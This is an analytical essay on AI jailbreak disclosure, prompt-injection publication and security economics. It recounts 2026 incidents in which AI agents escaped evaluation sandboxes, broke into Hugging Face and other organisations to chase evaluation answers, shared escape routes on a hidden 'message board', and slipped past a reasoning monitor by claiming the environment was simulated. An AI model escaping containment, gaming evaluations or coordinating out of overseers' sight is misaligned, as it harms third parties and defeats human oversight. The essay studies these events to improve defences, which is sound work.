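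Anthropic has much looser disclosure rules for ordinary security flaws. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* allows researchers to publish once they have agreed on the timing, and to report similar flaws to other companies. In June 2026, the US government had access to Claude Fable 5 shut down over an alleged jailbreak. Anthropic then opened a similar channel for reporting jailbreaks that help with hacking. Anyone can use it without a confidentiality agreement, publish after agreeing on a date, and tell other affected developers. It pays nothing and covers only Fable 5.

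Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference between the hacking channel and the biological one to outside pressure, because Anthropic needed to reassure the government about hacking. Pressure probably explains the timing, but there is also a practical reason to be more careful with biology. Developers can patch a flaw that a jailbroken model finds in their program, but no similar fix can protect people if a model gives out a recipe for a pathogen.

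There are other legitimate reasons for secrecy. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that attackers could use a published jailbreak before the developer blocks it. Some bounties also cover unreleased defences. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* invited attacks on classifiers before their release, and a participant who described the classifiers publicly would have given attackers a head start. Users of a hosted model also don't need an announcement, because they have no patch to install.

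These reasons justify an embargo, and perhaps permanent secrecy about the exact prompts and the harmful answers, but not a ban on revealing that a jailbreak existed, how serious it was or how long the repair took. Publishing a jailbreak that one developer has fixed may also be risky, because it might still work on another company's model. That is a good reason to keep it from the public and an equally good reason to tell the other company, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave find it unclear whether a participant may do so under either agreement.

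They want developers to let participants describe their work in general terms once the flaw is fixed or a set period has passed, and to make explicit exceptions for telling governments and other affected developers. Otherwise some researchers will avoid the bounties, and others will publish on social media without waiting for a fix. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, asks why anyone would sign such an agreement when they may not get paid.

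The two also suspect that developers ignore some reports for fear of lawsuits, since a record of a known danger could later help someone prove negligence. Legal scholars have warned of this incentive, but there is no direct evidence that it explains why Barton-Cooper got no reply, and an overworked safety team could also have failed to respond.

Testers can publish how well a model resists attack without publishing the attacks. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the chance that a single jailbreak attempt succeeds. For attempts to get help with chemical weapons, the chance was 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon, both tested in November 2026. The company keeps its test questions private. Gray Swan (2026) also does confidential work for AI developers, though it says it pays for the public tests itself and controls what it publishes. Its figures help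 buyers compare models, but they don't show how a developer responds when somebody reports a jailbreak.

### Who decides how serious a jailbreak is

Under both bounties, the developer grades jailbreaks using criteria that participants don't see. The developer has a motive to grade low, because a high grade can require it to pay a reward and cause it some embarrassment.

The government considered the reported jailbreak of Fable 5 serious enough to stop people from using the model, but Moussouris, to whom Anthropic had shown the government's report, thought the model was working as intended. According to her account in *The Atlantic*, which Willison (2026) quotes, Fable had refused to review some deliberately insecure code for security problems but complied when the testers asked it to fix the code. She says Anthropic did not pay her.

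Anthropic reached a similar view by testing other models. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* reports that several less capable models could find the same flaws. In one case Fable had also written code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could do that too. This evidence is relevant, but it comes from Anthropic, which wanted to put Fable back on sale.

Anthropic then drafted a scale for jailbreaks that help with hacking, in consultation with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, as Quartz (2026) reported. Anthropic scores a jailbreak on four points:

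- how far it takes attackers beyond the tools they already have
- how many different tasks it works on
- how little effort and skill it takes to turn it into a working attack
- how easily an attacker could get hold of it.

The sum determines a level from 0 to 4, with each level several times more serious than the one below. If the jailbreak gives attackers nothing new, it gets level 0 whatever its other scores. Reviewers may raise the level set by the sum, for instance if a fix is unlikely soon, but may not lower it.

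Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell before anyone knew of it would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would be at level 0 today because every scanner already detects the flaw.

On the fourth score, a public jailbreak gets full marks, while one that takes months of specialist work to find, and that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, can get zero. Publishing a jailbreak can therefore make it more severe by this measure, which is sensible if more attackers can then use it. But even if the reporter keeps quiet, the developer can't tell whether somebody else has found the same jailbreak (the unknown q in the earlier illustration), so a low score may be falsely reassuring.

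0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* bases a quarter of a jailbreak's score on the share of AI companies whose models it affects. A jailbreak that works on models from all five companies in a sample scores two points more, out of ten, than one that works on only one company's models. Anthropic's draft scale doesn't count affected companies, although a finder could use that count to see how many other developers to warn.

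In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, released the first version of its own framework for grading jailbreaks. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, compares it to CVSS. Kumari, in *Explained*, describes it as a common method for measuring attempts to get past safeguards against hacking, so jailbreaks for biological misuse still have no equivalent. A shared scale would make it harder for one developer to call a jailbreak trivial when another calls it critical. Developers could still grade reports about their own models, so Barton-Cooper and Gleave also want an independent expert to hear appeals and developers to publish how often they overrule the expert.

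### Proposals for a common route

Cattell and colleagues proposed in 2024 to take the decision away from the developer. Their scheme, coordinated flaw disclosure, defines a flaw as any unexpected behaviour outside what the developer intended the model to do. The developer first publishes a detailed description of the model's purpose and limits. When a report arrives, an automated process tries to reproduce the problem, and an independent panel settles disputes. Developers could avoid criticism by defining the purpose narrowly, so common uses that they didn't foresee can also count. The scheme covers bias and other faults as well as attacks. Cattell and colleagues were planning a pilot when they wrote.

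In July 2026, researchers from six US universities released FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that is closer to practical use. It sends reports of AI flaws into CERT/CC's existing process, so someone who finds a flaw doesn't need a contact at each developer. Barton-Cooper and Gleave call it a first step and caution that it depends on developers choosing to respond.

Anthropic's *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities* argued that developers needed a way to tell one another about significant risks and how to reduce them. The Frontier Model Forum has since brokered an agreement under which its members share such information. Outsiders can't tell how much members use the agreement, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the Forum to publish that.

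They propose an independent clearinghouse that would work much as CERT/CC does for software. It would check who is submitting a jailbreak, grade the jailbreak, and notify all affected developers and the relevant government bodies at the same time. The developers would have a limited period to fix the problem and could share data for training classifiers. The finder could then publish and receive a reward funded by the developers, and the clearinghouse would release figures on how long each company took.

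Such figures would be the most valuable part, since nobody outside the companies can now measure the exposure window for a reported jailbreak. The embargo is the weak point, because a universal jailbreak might affect a dozen developers, and the PHP leak showed how easily a secret gets out once many people share it. If one developer were slow to fix its model, the clearinghouse would also have to either publish while that model was still vulnerable or make everyone else wait. It could reduce both problems by never publishing the prompts.

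### Whether to publish individual prompt injections

The case for reporting attacks privately assumes that the developer can do something useful before publication. People who agree that prompt injection has no complete fix draw opposite conclusions from that.

*There Is Nothing Responsible About Disclosure Of Every Successful Prompt Injection* argues for openness. When a vendor blocks one malicious prompt, somebody finds another, often on the same day, so calling the first one fixed misleads customers. They need to see what an attacker could do with an AI agent before they decide how much power to give it. The essay compares prompt injections to malware. Security companies share each new virus quickly so that everybody can look out for it, rather than reporting it privately to Microsoft as a flaw in Windows. The essay would keep private disclosure for mistakes in an agent's design, which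 the vendor can correct.

Disesdi Susanna Cox, who writes a newsletter on AI security, argues that publishing successful attack prompts makes everyone less safe. She writes that defenders gain little, because training a system against even 50,000 prompts leaves almost unlimited variations. An attacker gains a starting point and can alter the prompt until it works. She thinks testers who keep public libraries of their prompts endanger their own clients. Miessler (2025) quotes her at length in *Thoughts on Prompt Injection OPSEC* and disagrees with her.

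Miessler replies that defenders need to see how attacks work, and that a defence that stops 50% to 90% of them is worth having. He offers no measurements for that range. He also thinks capable attackers can already generate and combine attack prompts automatically, so they learn little from publication. He says the testers he knows publish techniques but withhold the exact prompts that worked against a client.

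Cox's first premise is too strong. Peng and colleagues tested a jailbreak repair that uses a single example, and it also blocked most close variants, so defenders can learn something about many prompts from one. But there is also evidence for her worry about attackers. AISI's expert needed only 10 minutes to break one model because a public attack already worked on it. Capable attackers may not need published prompts, as Miessler says, but less skilled ones can copy them.

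Defenders have a safer way to share information about malware than about prompts used to attack AI models. Security companies can circulate a virus's hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the file, which lets others recognise the file without receiving a copy. The hash of a prompt would match only that exact wording, so an attacker could evade it by changing a word. For a warning to be useful, defenders would have to share the prompt itself, which would give recipients the attack.

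Operators usually need to know what an attack can make an assistant do more than they need its exact wording. For example, if an assistant can read incoming email and send files to anyone, an injection hidden in an email could make it send out confidential documents. An operator who learns this can require a person to approve each outgoing file, which limits the damage however the injection is worded. A researcher can publish and demonstrate this weakness while giving the working prompt only to the vendor and to people who build filters. Miessler's testers already do something similar, and the essay comparing prompt injections to malware also recommends that disclosures concentrate on an agent's design. Cox's objection still applies to the public libraries of ready-made prompts, especially for products whose operators haven't yet limited what the agent can do.

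## Whether publicised attacks raise security budgets and change practice

An operator who reads about an attack on someone else still has to decide how much to spend on preventing attacks. The accounting scholars Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb published the standard economic model of that decision in 2002.

### Why an incident should raise a budget

In the Gordon-Loeb model, a company believes that it will suffer a breach with probability v if it spends nothing more on security, and that the breach would cost it L. Spending z lowers the probability, but each extra dollar lowers it by less than the one before. In one version, the remaining probability is v/(az + 1), where a measures how much protection a given sum buys. The company should keep spending as long as another dollar removes more than a dollar of expected loss. With this formula, it should stop when az + 1 equals the square root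 of avL.

Suppose that a breach would cost $100 million and that a is one per million dollars. The company first puts v at 10%, then raises it to 30% after reading about a break-in at a similar company.

| Believed v | Best budget | Remaining chance of a breach | Budget plus expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $2.2 million | 3.2% | $5.3 million |
| 30% | $4.5 million | 5.5% | $10.0 million |

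When the believed risk triples from 10% to 30%, the best budget roughly doubles. Under this formula, the best budget never exceeds a quarter of the loss the company would expect if it spent nothing. In this example, ignoring a real warning costs the company more than acting on a false one. If the true probability is 30% and it keeps the smaller budget, it is about $1.7 million worse off on average, compared with about $1 million if the probability is still 10% and it adopts the larger budget.

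A larger budget does not mean that the company is safer, so budgets alone cannot show whether a disclosure helped. If the news also taught attackers enough to raise the true probability to 30%, the company spends twice as much and still faces a higher chance of a breach than before. A disclosure can also reduce both spending and risk. If it shows defenders a cheap and effective precaution, a goes up. Doubling a while v stays at 10% cuts the best budget to $1.7 million and the remaining risk to 2.2%.

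The model covers one company making one decision, with no attacker who reacts to the defence or moves on to a weaker target. It assumes that the company knows v, and that spending produces protection without the company hiring people or rebuilding systems. L includes only the losses that the company itself expects to bear. If it expected others to bear three quarters of the $100 million, its best budget at a v of 30% would be $1.7 million instead of $4.5 million. Publicity can therefore also raise a budget by exposing the company to lost customers, lawsuits or regulation over harm to others. This matters for AI developers, because in the main incidents of 2026 their models broke into other organisations' systems.

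### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability with ExploitGym, an evaluation that asks AI agents to find and exploit software flaws. The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated computing environments meant to keep them off the internet. They got out, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into part of the production systems of Hugging Face, which runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the agents ran code on 41 of the servers that process datasets and downloaded four private code repositories.

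No human directed the attack. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes Hugging Face's conclusion that the agents were trying to cheat on an evaluation, because they had inferred that the site might hold the solutions. The attack did not help them cheat. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that most of the agents already had the answer its grader would accept, but carried on because they had read online about a stricter version of the grader.

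Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. Three days later, one of OpenAI's monitoring tools flagged unusual use of credentials. OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that Hugging Face had already done so, which is how OpenAI learned that it was the attacker. OpenAI disclosed this publicly on 21 July.

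This intrusion was unusual because the attacker's owner came forward, helped the victim and published a 37-page technical report. Criminals don't do that, so other organisations learned more from this case than they would from most break-ins. The case is also poor evidence about state sabotage, where the attacker intends the harm and nobody may ever explain it.

### What the attack changed and what publicity changed

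Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company had closed the flaws used to get in, rebuilt the affected machines, revoked the stolen credentials and tightened the rules for what may run on its clusters. It had also changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. The attackers had moved through its systems over a weekend, so weekend cover had probably been a weakness. Hugging Face made these changes before it published the report, so they are effects of the attack and would presumably have followed even if the company had not disclosed it.

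OpenAI's first measures also came before its own announcement. It began stopping ExploitGym runs on 19 July. The next day it blocked the evaluation altogether and disconnected the research environment from the internet. By 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the internal research model behind most of the attack.

The larger measures came in August, when the whole industry was watching. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model is rewarded for completing tasks, for two weeks on the models it intended to release. It used the time to strengthen its research environments and test them with its own attacks, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). On 26 August its largest planned training run was still on hold. Publicity may have made the pause longer or easier to justify, but OpenAI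 attributes its stricter safeguards both to the incident and, separately, to the abilities of its upcoming Astra model. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of the pause Astra alone would have prompted.

Other organisations' responses are better evidence of the effect of publicity, since they could hardly have reacted to an incident they had not heard of. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026), which hundreds of security chiefs had reviewed, came out on 27 July, eleven days after Hugging Face's announcement. Elastic, which sells security software, matched each stage of Hugging Face's published timeline to a detection rule that its customers can switch on. It calls the attackers' path familiar and says its rules already covered such behaviour. Elastic has a commercial interest in this claim, but if it is right, some organisations could improve their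 defences by switching on such rules, without spending more.

The agents had escaped through flaws in Artifactory, JFrog's program for storing and delivering software packages. OpenAI reported the flaws to JFrog privately. Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, points to the release notes for a new version of Artifactory, which list eight flaws credited to OpenAI. The private report led to the fix, and publicity gave operators a reason to install the new version quickly.

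When Hugging Face's staff first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, the models' safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator's request from an attacker's. The company used an open-weight model on its own machines instead. Contact between the two companies has since led OpenAI (2026) to admit Hugging Face to a programme that gives trusted defenders access to the hacking abilities of OpenAI's models.

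Publication also helped the agents. On 19 July, OpenAI's agents found that a machine they were working on had a recently disclosed flaw in its Linux kernel. They fetched the published exploit, adapted it and took control of the machine. This is the danger described earlier for operators who patch slowly, but here the operator was a leading AI company and its own agents carried out the attack.

### Plans, staff time and money

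None of these accounts includes a spending figure. OpenAI writes that its response required substantial engineering effort, "at significant cost and delays to frontier research", and that it is investing significantly more computing power in monitoring. Hugging Face hired outside investigators. Without figures from before and after, it is impossible to calculate how much either company's security budget changed.

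A training pause diverts expensive staff and equipment to other work, even if this doesn't appear in a security budget. That makes it stronger evidence of commitment than a promise to improve. But a company can pause for two weeks and then return to its old level of security spending.

The "Changes made" section of OpenAI's technical report includes some tools that OpenAI is still developing, such as one to halt evaluations across the company. But OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring, in which an automated system reads the reasoning that a model writes out as it works, for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. It had such monitors before July but was not running them on the evaluations that led to the intrusion.

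OpenAI believes that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. It also found that adding the instructions and software that surround the public version of ChatGPT made models over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. Both results are encouraging, but they come from OpenAI's own tests and mainly concern a repeat of the same incident. OpenAI had already used that incident to improve the monitor's ability to spot this kind of behaviour, so the monitor should do well on it.

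### Anthropic's search through its own records

Publicity had its clearest effect at a competitor. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to search its own records for similar incidents. It started on 23 July and stopped all its hacking evaluations the same day. By the next day, a search of 141,006 evaluation runs had found three incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems, the earliest in April. Anthropic notified the victims on 27 July and published on 30 July.

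The cause was different from OpenAI's. Claude had been told that it had no internet access, but Anthropic and an outside company that built the tests had misunderstood each other and left a connection open, so no model had to break out. That makes the review more impressive as an effect of disclosure, because Anthropic found a different failure from the one it had read about, and checking only for the Artifactory flaw would have missed it.

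The victims were three organisations, not AI systems. One was a company that happened to share its name with the fictional target of an exercise, and Claude got into a database with several hundred rows of its data. Another was a security company whose scanner automatically installed a malicious package that Claude had published. The third had a web application that Claude attacked after scanning about 9,000 targets. Claude used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords and pages that required no login, so these organisations needed ordinary security more than special protection against AI.

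They also needed somebody to tell them about the break-in, because a victim can't revise v in response to a breach it doesn't know about. Anthropic could reach two of the three at first, and neither had noticed the break-in. Without OpenAI's disclosure, they might have found out much later.

The quick search missed a set of runs that also had internet access, according to a later assessment by Anthropic. The company found them in August while collecting records for METR, a non-profit that tests AI models and was preparing an independent investigation. They included a fourth break-in, from January 2026. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records. An automated first stage picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review, and no further cases of similar severity emerged. All four incidents had occurred in tests built by the same partner. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million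 transcripts to find four models* treats this as evidence of a problem with suppliers rather than four separate failures.

Anthropic also revised its explanation. In July it had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a model failure, because Claude had believed it was in a simulation. It now thinks the models were biased towards that belief, despite considerable evidence against it, and were reckless in pursuing their task. In the most serious case, researchers reran Claude Mythos 5 from points in the record with stronger hints that the systems were real, and it continued the attack until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic admits that its wish to disclose quickly limited its first analysis. A developer who relied on the July account might have checked its network settings but not changed its training, so early disclosure can make the explanation less accurate. Developers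 should still publish the facts early but be more tentative about the causes.

Some changes at Anthropic clearly followed from the summer's disclosures. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) credits OpenAI's announcement with showing that the company should strengthen the sandbox itself as well as configure it correctly. Anthropic moved its riskiest internal tests to better isolated systems and built a classifier that blocks escape attempts, ends the task and alerts a person. Outside testers who use models with reduced safeguards must now check before every evaluation that the sandbox is sealed, tell the model exactly what it may attack and watch the run live. They should also confirm that each task can be solved, since agents tend to look for other routes when it can't. That precaution fits the OpenAI case too, where 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with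 one another were ones that no OpenAI model had ever solved.

Anthropic also used the details OpenAI had published to build simulated versions of the Hugging Face attack, and tested its own models on them. Like a published exploit, the disclosure let defenders test their own systems in the same situation without suffering an attack first.

When Anthropic tried the new monitors on the old incidents, the ones that block actions as they happen worked reliably. A monitor that reviews a model's written reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 attack, because it accepted the model's claim that the environment was simulated.

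### Why 150 engineers moved before the incidents

Anthropic's August post also describes the largest shift of staff in any of these accounts. About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy, some researchers left model training to work on safeguards, and product teams paused most new features. The effort began in early April, more than three months before OpenAI's disclosure, so the July incidents did not prompt it. By early summer, most of the teams had met the conditions for returning to their normal work.

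Anthropic gives other reasons for it. Its Mythos model was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, its staff were using many more autonomous agents, and its infrastructure was growing faster than its defences. In Gordon-Loeb terms, the company raised its estimates of both v and L from what it knew about itself. If those engineers cost $400,000 a year each and spent three months on the work (both figures are assumptions), the work cost about $15 million in staff time, not counting the delayed products.

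The effort blocked outgoing traffic from computing clusters by default and reduced the number of accounts with access to model weights, among other improvements. But Anthropic concedes that the effort missed evaluations, especially those that outside companies ran, and the April break-in happened in one of these. A company can therefore commit a lot of money and staff to security without improving the part of its defences that fails next. OpenAI's disclosure added information about where to look more than a reason to spend.

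In the same month, Anthropic also froze changes to the tasks it uses for reinforcement learning, after finding that flawed tasks were accumulating faster than reviewers could handle them. It flagged more than 10% of the tasks for problems such as rewarding a model for cheating. No publicised attack prompted the freeze either. In one simulated test, newer Claude models took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. Anthropic tentatively attributes the general improvement to better training tasks, and publicity probably contributed little.

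### OpenAI's second failure

On 20 September, less than a month after OpenAI published its plan of action, an agent in one of its training runs again got around the restrictions on its internet access. Its task was to identify a person from clues in a blog post. When its searches failed, it found a gap in the network filtering and used it to query a public chatbot. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) quotes OpenAI's report, in which the company admits that its case for the system's safety had assumed the model could not reach the live internet.

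Detection had improved greatly by September. In July, agents reached the internet on the 8th, but OpenAI did not connect its own systems with the attack on Hugging Face until the 20th. In September, monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026). The September breach was also much less serious than breaking into another company, since the agent sent the chatbot some test queries and then 18 more questions.

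The response did not go as well. The run should have stopped automatically but didn't, and staff were unsure whether it was supposed to. They stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. In August, OpenAI had written that for the most severe alerts it expected staff to pause the activity unless they could show within 30 minutes that the alert was false. If this alert was in that class, they missed the target by about two hours.

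This looks like what happened to the repaired versions of KataGo. OpenAI had closed the routes it knew about, and the agent found another. The same thing had happened faster in July. After agents took Artifactory down, OpenAI brought a rebuilt version online early on 6 July with the known weakness blocked. Three attempts to reach outside addresses failed that day, but within two days agents had regained internet access through a different flaw.

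The September escape therefore counts against the claim that publicity had made OpenAI's sandboxes secure, but it doesn't show that publicity had no effect. OpenAI had learned to notice such a failure sooner and take it more seriously, but not yet to prevent or stop one. The faster alert is consistent with the monitoring that OpenAI expanded after July, and the company reacted more strongly than it had then, although the event was less harmful. It paused all other training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models until it had validated the repair and attacked the system again itself. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) also links the pause to the escape.

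### Warnings that stayed inside

OpenAI's August reports first made public several signs of trouble that came before the July intrusion. For weeks, agents that were meant to work separately had been leaving notes for one another in Artifactory. On this "message board", as OpenAI calls it, they shared ways of reaching the internet.

| Date in 2026 | What people at OpenAI saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
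| Late May | One team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who later handled the July incident did not know how significant this was |
| 27 June | An alert led responders to ExploitGym agents using the message board | On-call staff advised that the evaluation did not have to stop |
| 5 July | Investigators found that agents had gained administrator control of Artifactory | OpenAI took it offline and rebuilt it, then resumed hacking evaluations on 7 July |
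| 19 July | An alert flagged unusual use of credentials | OpenAI began stopping the evaluation and found the link to Hugging Face |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed several signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI largely agrees, saying that in hindsight some of the signs should have triggered an earlier response.

Almost everything known about May and June comes from OpenAI. It invited METR and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research to carry out an outside review, but asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). METR and Redwood Research (2026) had three people at OpenAI's offices over a total of six days. They could check how the agents behaved during the attack, but not whether the company had handled the earlier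 warnings as it says.

The day before OpenAI announced its part in the attack, it disclosed another problem in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). It had paused internal access to a model built for long tasks after seeing failures that its usual tests had not caught, and had then developed new tests and safeguards. But it left those safeguards off in the ExploitGym runs to measure what the models could do without them. OpenAI had applied the lesson from the first problem to internal use, but the next failure came in an evaluation, as it did at Anthropic.

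After the first companies disclosed incidents, others did too. On 4 August, AISI reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during an AISI test that deliberately gave the model internet access. OpenAI describes two unsanctioned actions by GPT-5.6 Sol in AISI's tests, one of which involved an access token that another laboratory's agent had left in public view. Meta has also disclosed an incident, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. The increase in disclosures may partly reflect more incidents, since the models were improving. But Anthropic's incidents were months old when it found them, so at least some of the increase came from people looking for incidents.

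### What earlier disclosure could have changed

Nobody can rerun the summer with an announcement in early June, so what follows is inference.

Earlier disclosure would probably have helped other laboratories most. Anthropic began its search two days after OpenAI's disclosure and needed about a day to find three incidents. OpenAI's agents had first reached the internet through Artifactory on 26 May, eight weeks before the company disclosed it. If OpenAI had announced within days that its agents were evading network restrictions, Anthropic might have found the January and April break-ins well before July. The victims could have replaced stolen credentials sooner, and Anthropic could have prevented any break-ins that had not yet happened. A short statement that agents had reached the internet from a sealed environment, without the method, would have been enough to start a search elsewhere, and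 attackers would have learned very little from it.

The benefit to Hugging Face is less certain. On 26 May, agents used six exposed user tokens to write to its site, though OpenAI has no evidence that this was connected with the July attack. A warning could have led Hugging Face to cancel those tokens and look for others that users had left in public. The July attack began with 14 such credentials, found in a public dataset on Hugging Face's site, so a thorough search might have removed the agents' starting point. But the agents also exploited unreported flaws in Hugging Face's software, and they were persistent enough that they might have reached those flaws another way.

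An earlier report to JFrog might have made less difference than it seems. On 6 July, OpenAI told JFrog about the flaw that had given agents administrator control, ten days after the agents first exploited it. The agents escaped two days later through a separate flaw. An earlier report would have helped only if it had prompted JFrog to examine the rest of the program and find the second flaw.

All of this assumes that OpenAI understood what it had seen. One team noticed the behaviour in late May, but the people who could have stopped the evaluations did not appreciate what it meant, so OpenAI was not in a position to disclose the danger. The most useful early report might therefore have been an internal one. If those people had received the team's observation with a clear account of the risk, or if the staff on call on 27 June had stopped the run, OpenAI might have prevented the attack without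 publishing anything. Other laboratories would then have had no Hugging Face incident to learn from, and Anthropic might still not know about its own incident.

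## What an attacker loses by using an exploit early

The agents that broke into Hugging Face used whatever flaws they found straight away. A government or criminal group with an exploit nobody else knows of can instead save it for a better occasion. An attacker that uses its exploit now may lose it, because the victim may notice the intrusion, trace it to the flaw and get the flaw fixed. Waiting is also risky, since somebody else may find and report the same flaw, leading to a fix before the exploit has achieved anything.

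### A model of when to strike

*Timing of cyber conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014) models an attacker's choice of when to use an exploit. The model divides time into periods, such as years, and uses six quantities.

- The stakes, s, are what the attacker would gain by using the exploit this year. The attacker knows this year's stakes and how often each level occurs, but not what next year will bring.
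- The threshold, T, is the lowest level of stakes at which the attacker will strike.
- G(T) is the average gain from a strike, given that the attacker strikes only at T or above.
- Stealth, S, is the chance that the exploit still works next year if the attacker uses it now.
- Persistence, P, is the chance that it still works next year if the attacker doesn't use it.
- The discount rate, w, is what a gain next year is worth today. At 0.9, a dollar next year is worth 90 cents now.

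Let V be the value of the exploit to its owner. In a year when the stakes reach the threshold, the attacker gains G(T) on average and keeps an exploit that may still work, worth wSV. In any other year the attacker gains nothing and keeps an exploit worth wPV. Weighting the two cases by how often they occur gives

V = Pr(s ≥ T)(G(T) + wSV) + (1 − Pr(s ≥ T))wPV.

V appears on both sides because the attacker faces the same choice again next year. Solving for it gives

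V = Pr(s ≥ T)G(T) / [(1 − wP) + Pr(s ≥ T)w(P − S)].

Axelrod and Iliev illustrate this with a die. Each year's stakes are equally likely to be 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 or 6. Suppose w is 0.9, P is 0.8 and S is 0.1, so the exploit usually lasts if unused but rarely survives use. An attacker who strikes only when the stakes are 3 or more does so in two years out of three and gains an average of 4.5 each time. The top of the fraction is then 3 and the bottom is 0.28 + 0.42 = 0.70, so the exploit is worth 4.29. The table gives the value for other policies and for stealthier exploits, with P still at 0.8.

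| Strike when stakes reach | S = 0.1 | S = 0.4 | S = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (always) | 3.85 | 5.47 | 12.50 |
| 2 | 4.14 | 5.75 | 11.90 |
| 3 | 4.29 | 5.77 | 10.71 |
| 4 | 4.20 | 5.43 | 8.93 |
| 5 | 3.74 | 4.58 | 6.55 |
| 6 | 2.60 | 2.94 | 3.57 |

With the least stealthy exploit, the best policy is to wait for a 3, though striking every year is only about 10% worse. Waiting for a 6 is much worse, because somebody will probably fix the flaw first. When S is 0.8, using the exploit doesn't shorten its life, so the attacker should strike every year.

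### Why stealth and persistence have opposite effects on timing

Striking now is worth s + wSV and waiting is worth wPV, so the attacker should strike whenever s is greater than w(P − S)V. In the first column of the table, this threshold is 0.9 × 0.7 × 4.29, or 2.7, so 3 is the lowest roll worth using.

What an attacker loses by using an exploit now depends on the gap between its persistence (P), the chance that it stays usable if left unused, and its stealth (S), the chance that it stays usable after use. Both make an exploit more valuable, but higher persistence widens the gap and gives the attacker more reason to wait, while higher stealth narrows it and makes earlier use more attractive.

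When an attacker should use an exploit also depends on how much the stakes vary. Criminals who sell stolen card numbers gain about the same from an attack in any month, so they should attack at once and keep going. For a state, the stakes can be far higher in a war or a crisis than in an ordinary year. If the six levels are worth 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, and S is 0.4, the best threshold rises from the third level to the fourth. Axelrod and Iliev therefore warn defenders not to judge their exposure by the attacks they see in quiet times.

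Axelrod and Iliev also tried their model on real cases, including Stuxnet. In 2012 an Iranian attack spread to 30,000 workstations at the oil company Saudi Aramco, which noticed promptly and had cleaned up within four days. Axelrod and Iliev think Iran used such an easily detected attack early because the stakes were high, as it wanted to show that it was not passive. In a trade case, China stopped exporting rare-earth minerals in 2010 after Japan detained a Chinese fishing captain, and importing countries responded by investing in production elsewhere. Axelrod and Iliev think China should have waited for a more important dispute.

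These cases are weak tests of the model because nobody measured the stakes, stealth or persistence beforehand. An early attack can therefore count either as evidence of high stakes or as a mistake by the attacker.

### How long unreported exploits last

Persistence is easier to estimate than stakes. Axelrod and Iliev estimated it at close to 1 for browser flaws, because others had independently found only 3% to 5% of a set of flaws in Chrome and Firefox over three years.

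*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017) uses records of more than 200 exploits from a private group that kept many of them secret between 2002 and 2016. An exploit lasted 6.9 years on average after the group found the flaw. A quarter lasted no more than 1.5 years, and another quarter lasted more than 9.5 years. In a typical year, outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7% of the flaws in the stockpile.

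If the risk is the same every year, an average life of 6.9 years corresponds to a P of about 0.87. Exploits the group bought from others lasted only 1.4 years on average, which gives a P of about 0.49. Ablon and Bogart suggest that anyone who wants exploits to last should develop them in-house. The records come from a single group, though, and the flaws it exploited may have been unusually hard to find.

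Other data show more overlap between finders. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) examined more than 2,600 flaws reported to software developers and found that 12.7% had been reported by at least two independent parties. The rate was 10.8% for Chrome, 14% for Firefox and 21.9% for Android. These rates cover several years of reports, so they can't be compared directly with the annual 5.7%. People who report flaws may also use similar tools and look in similar places, whereas Ablon and Bogart suspect that private exploit developers search differently.

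### What faster discovery does to the attacker's choice

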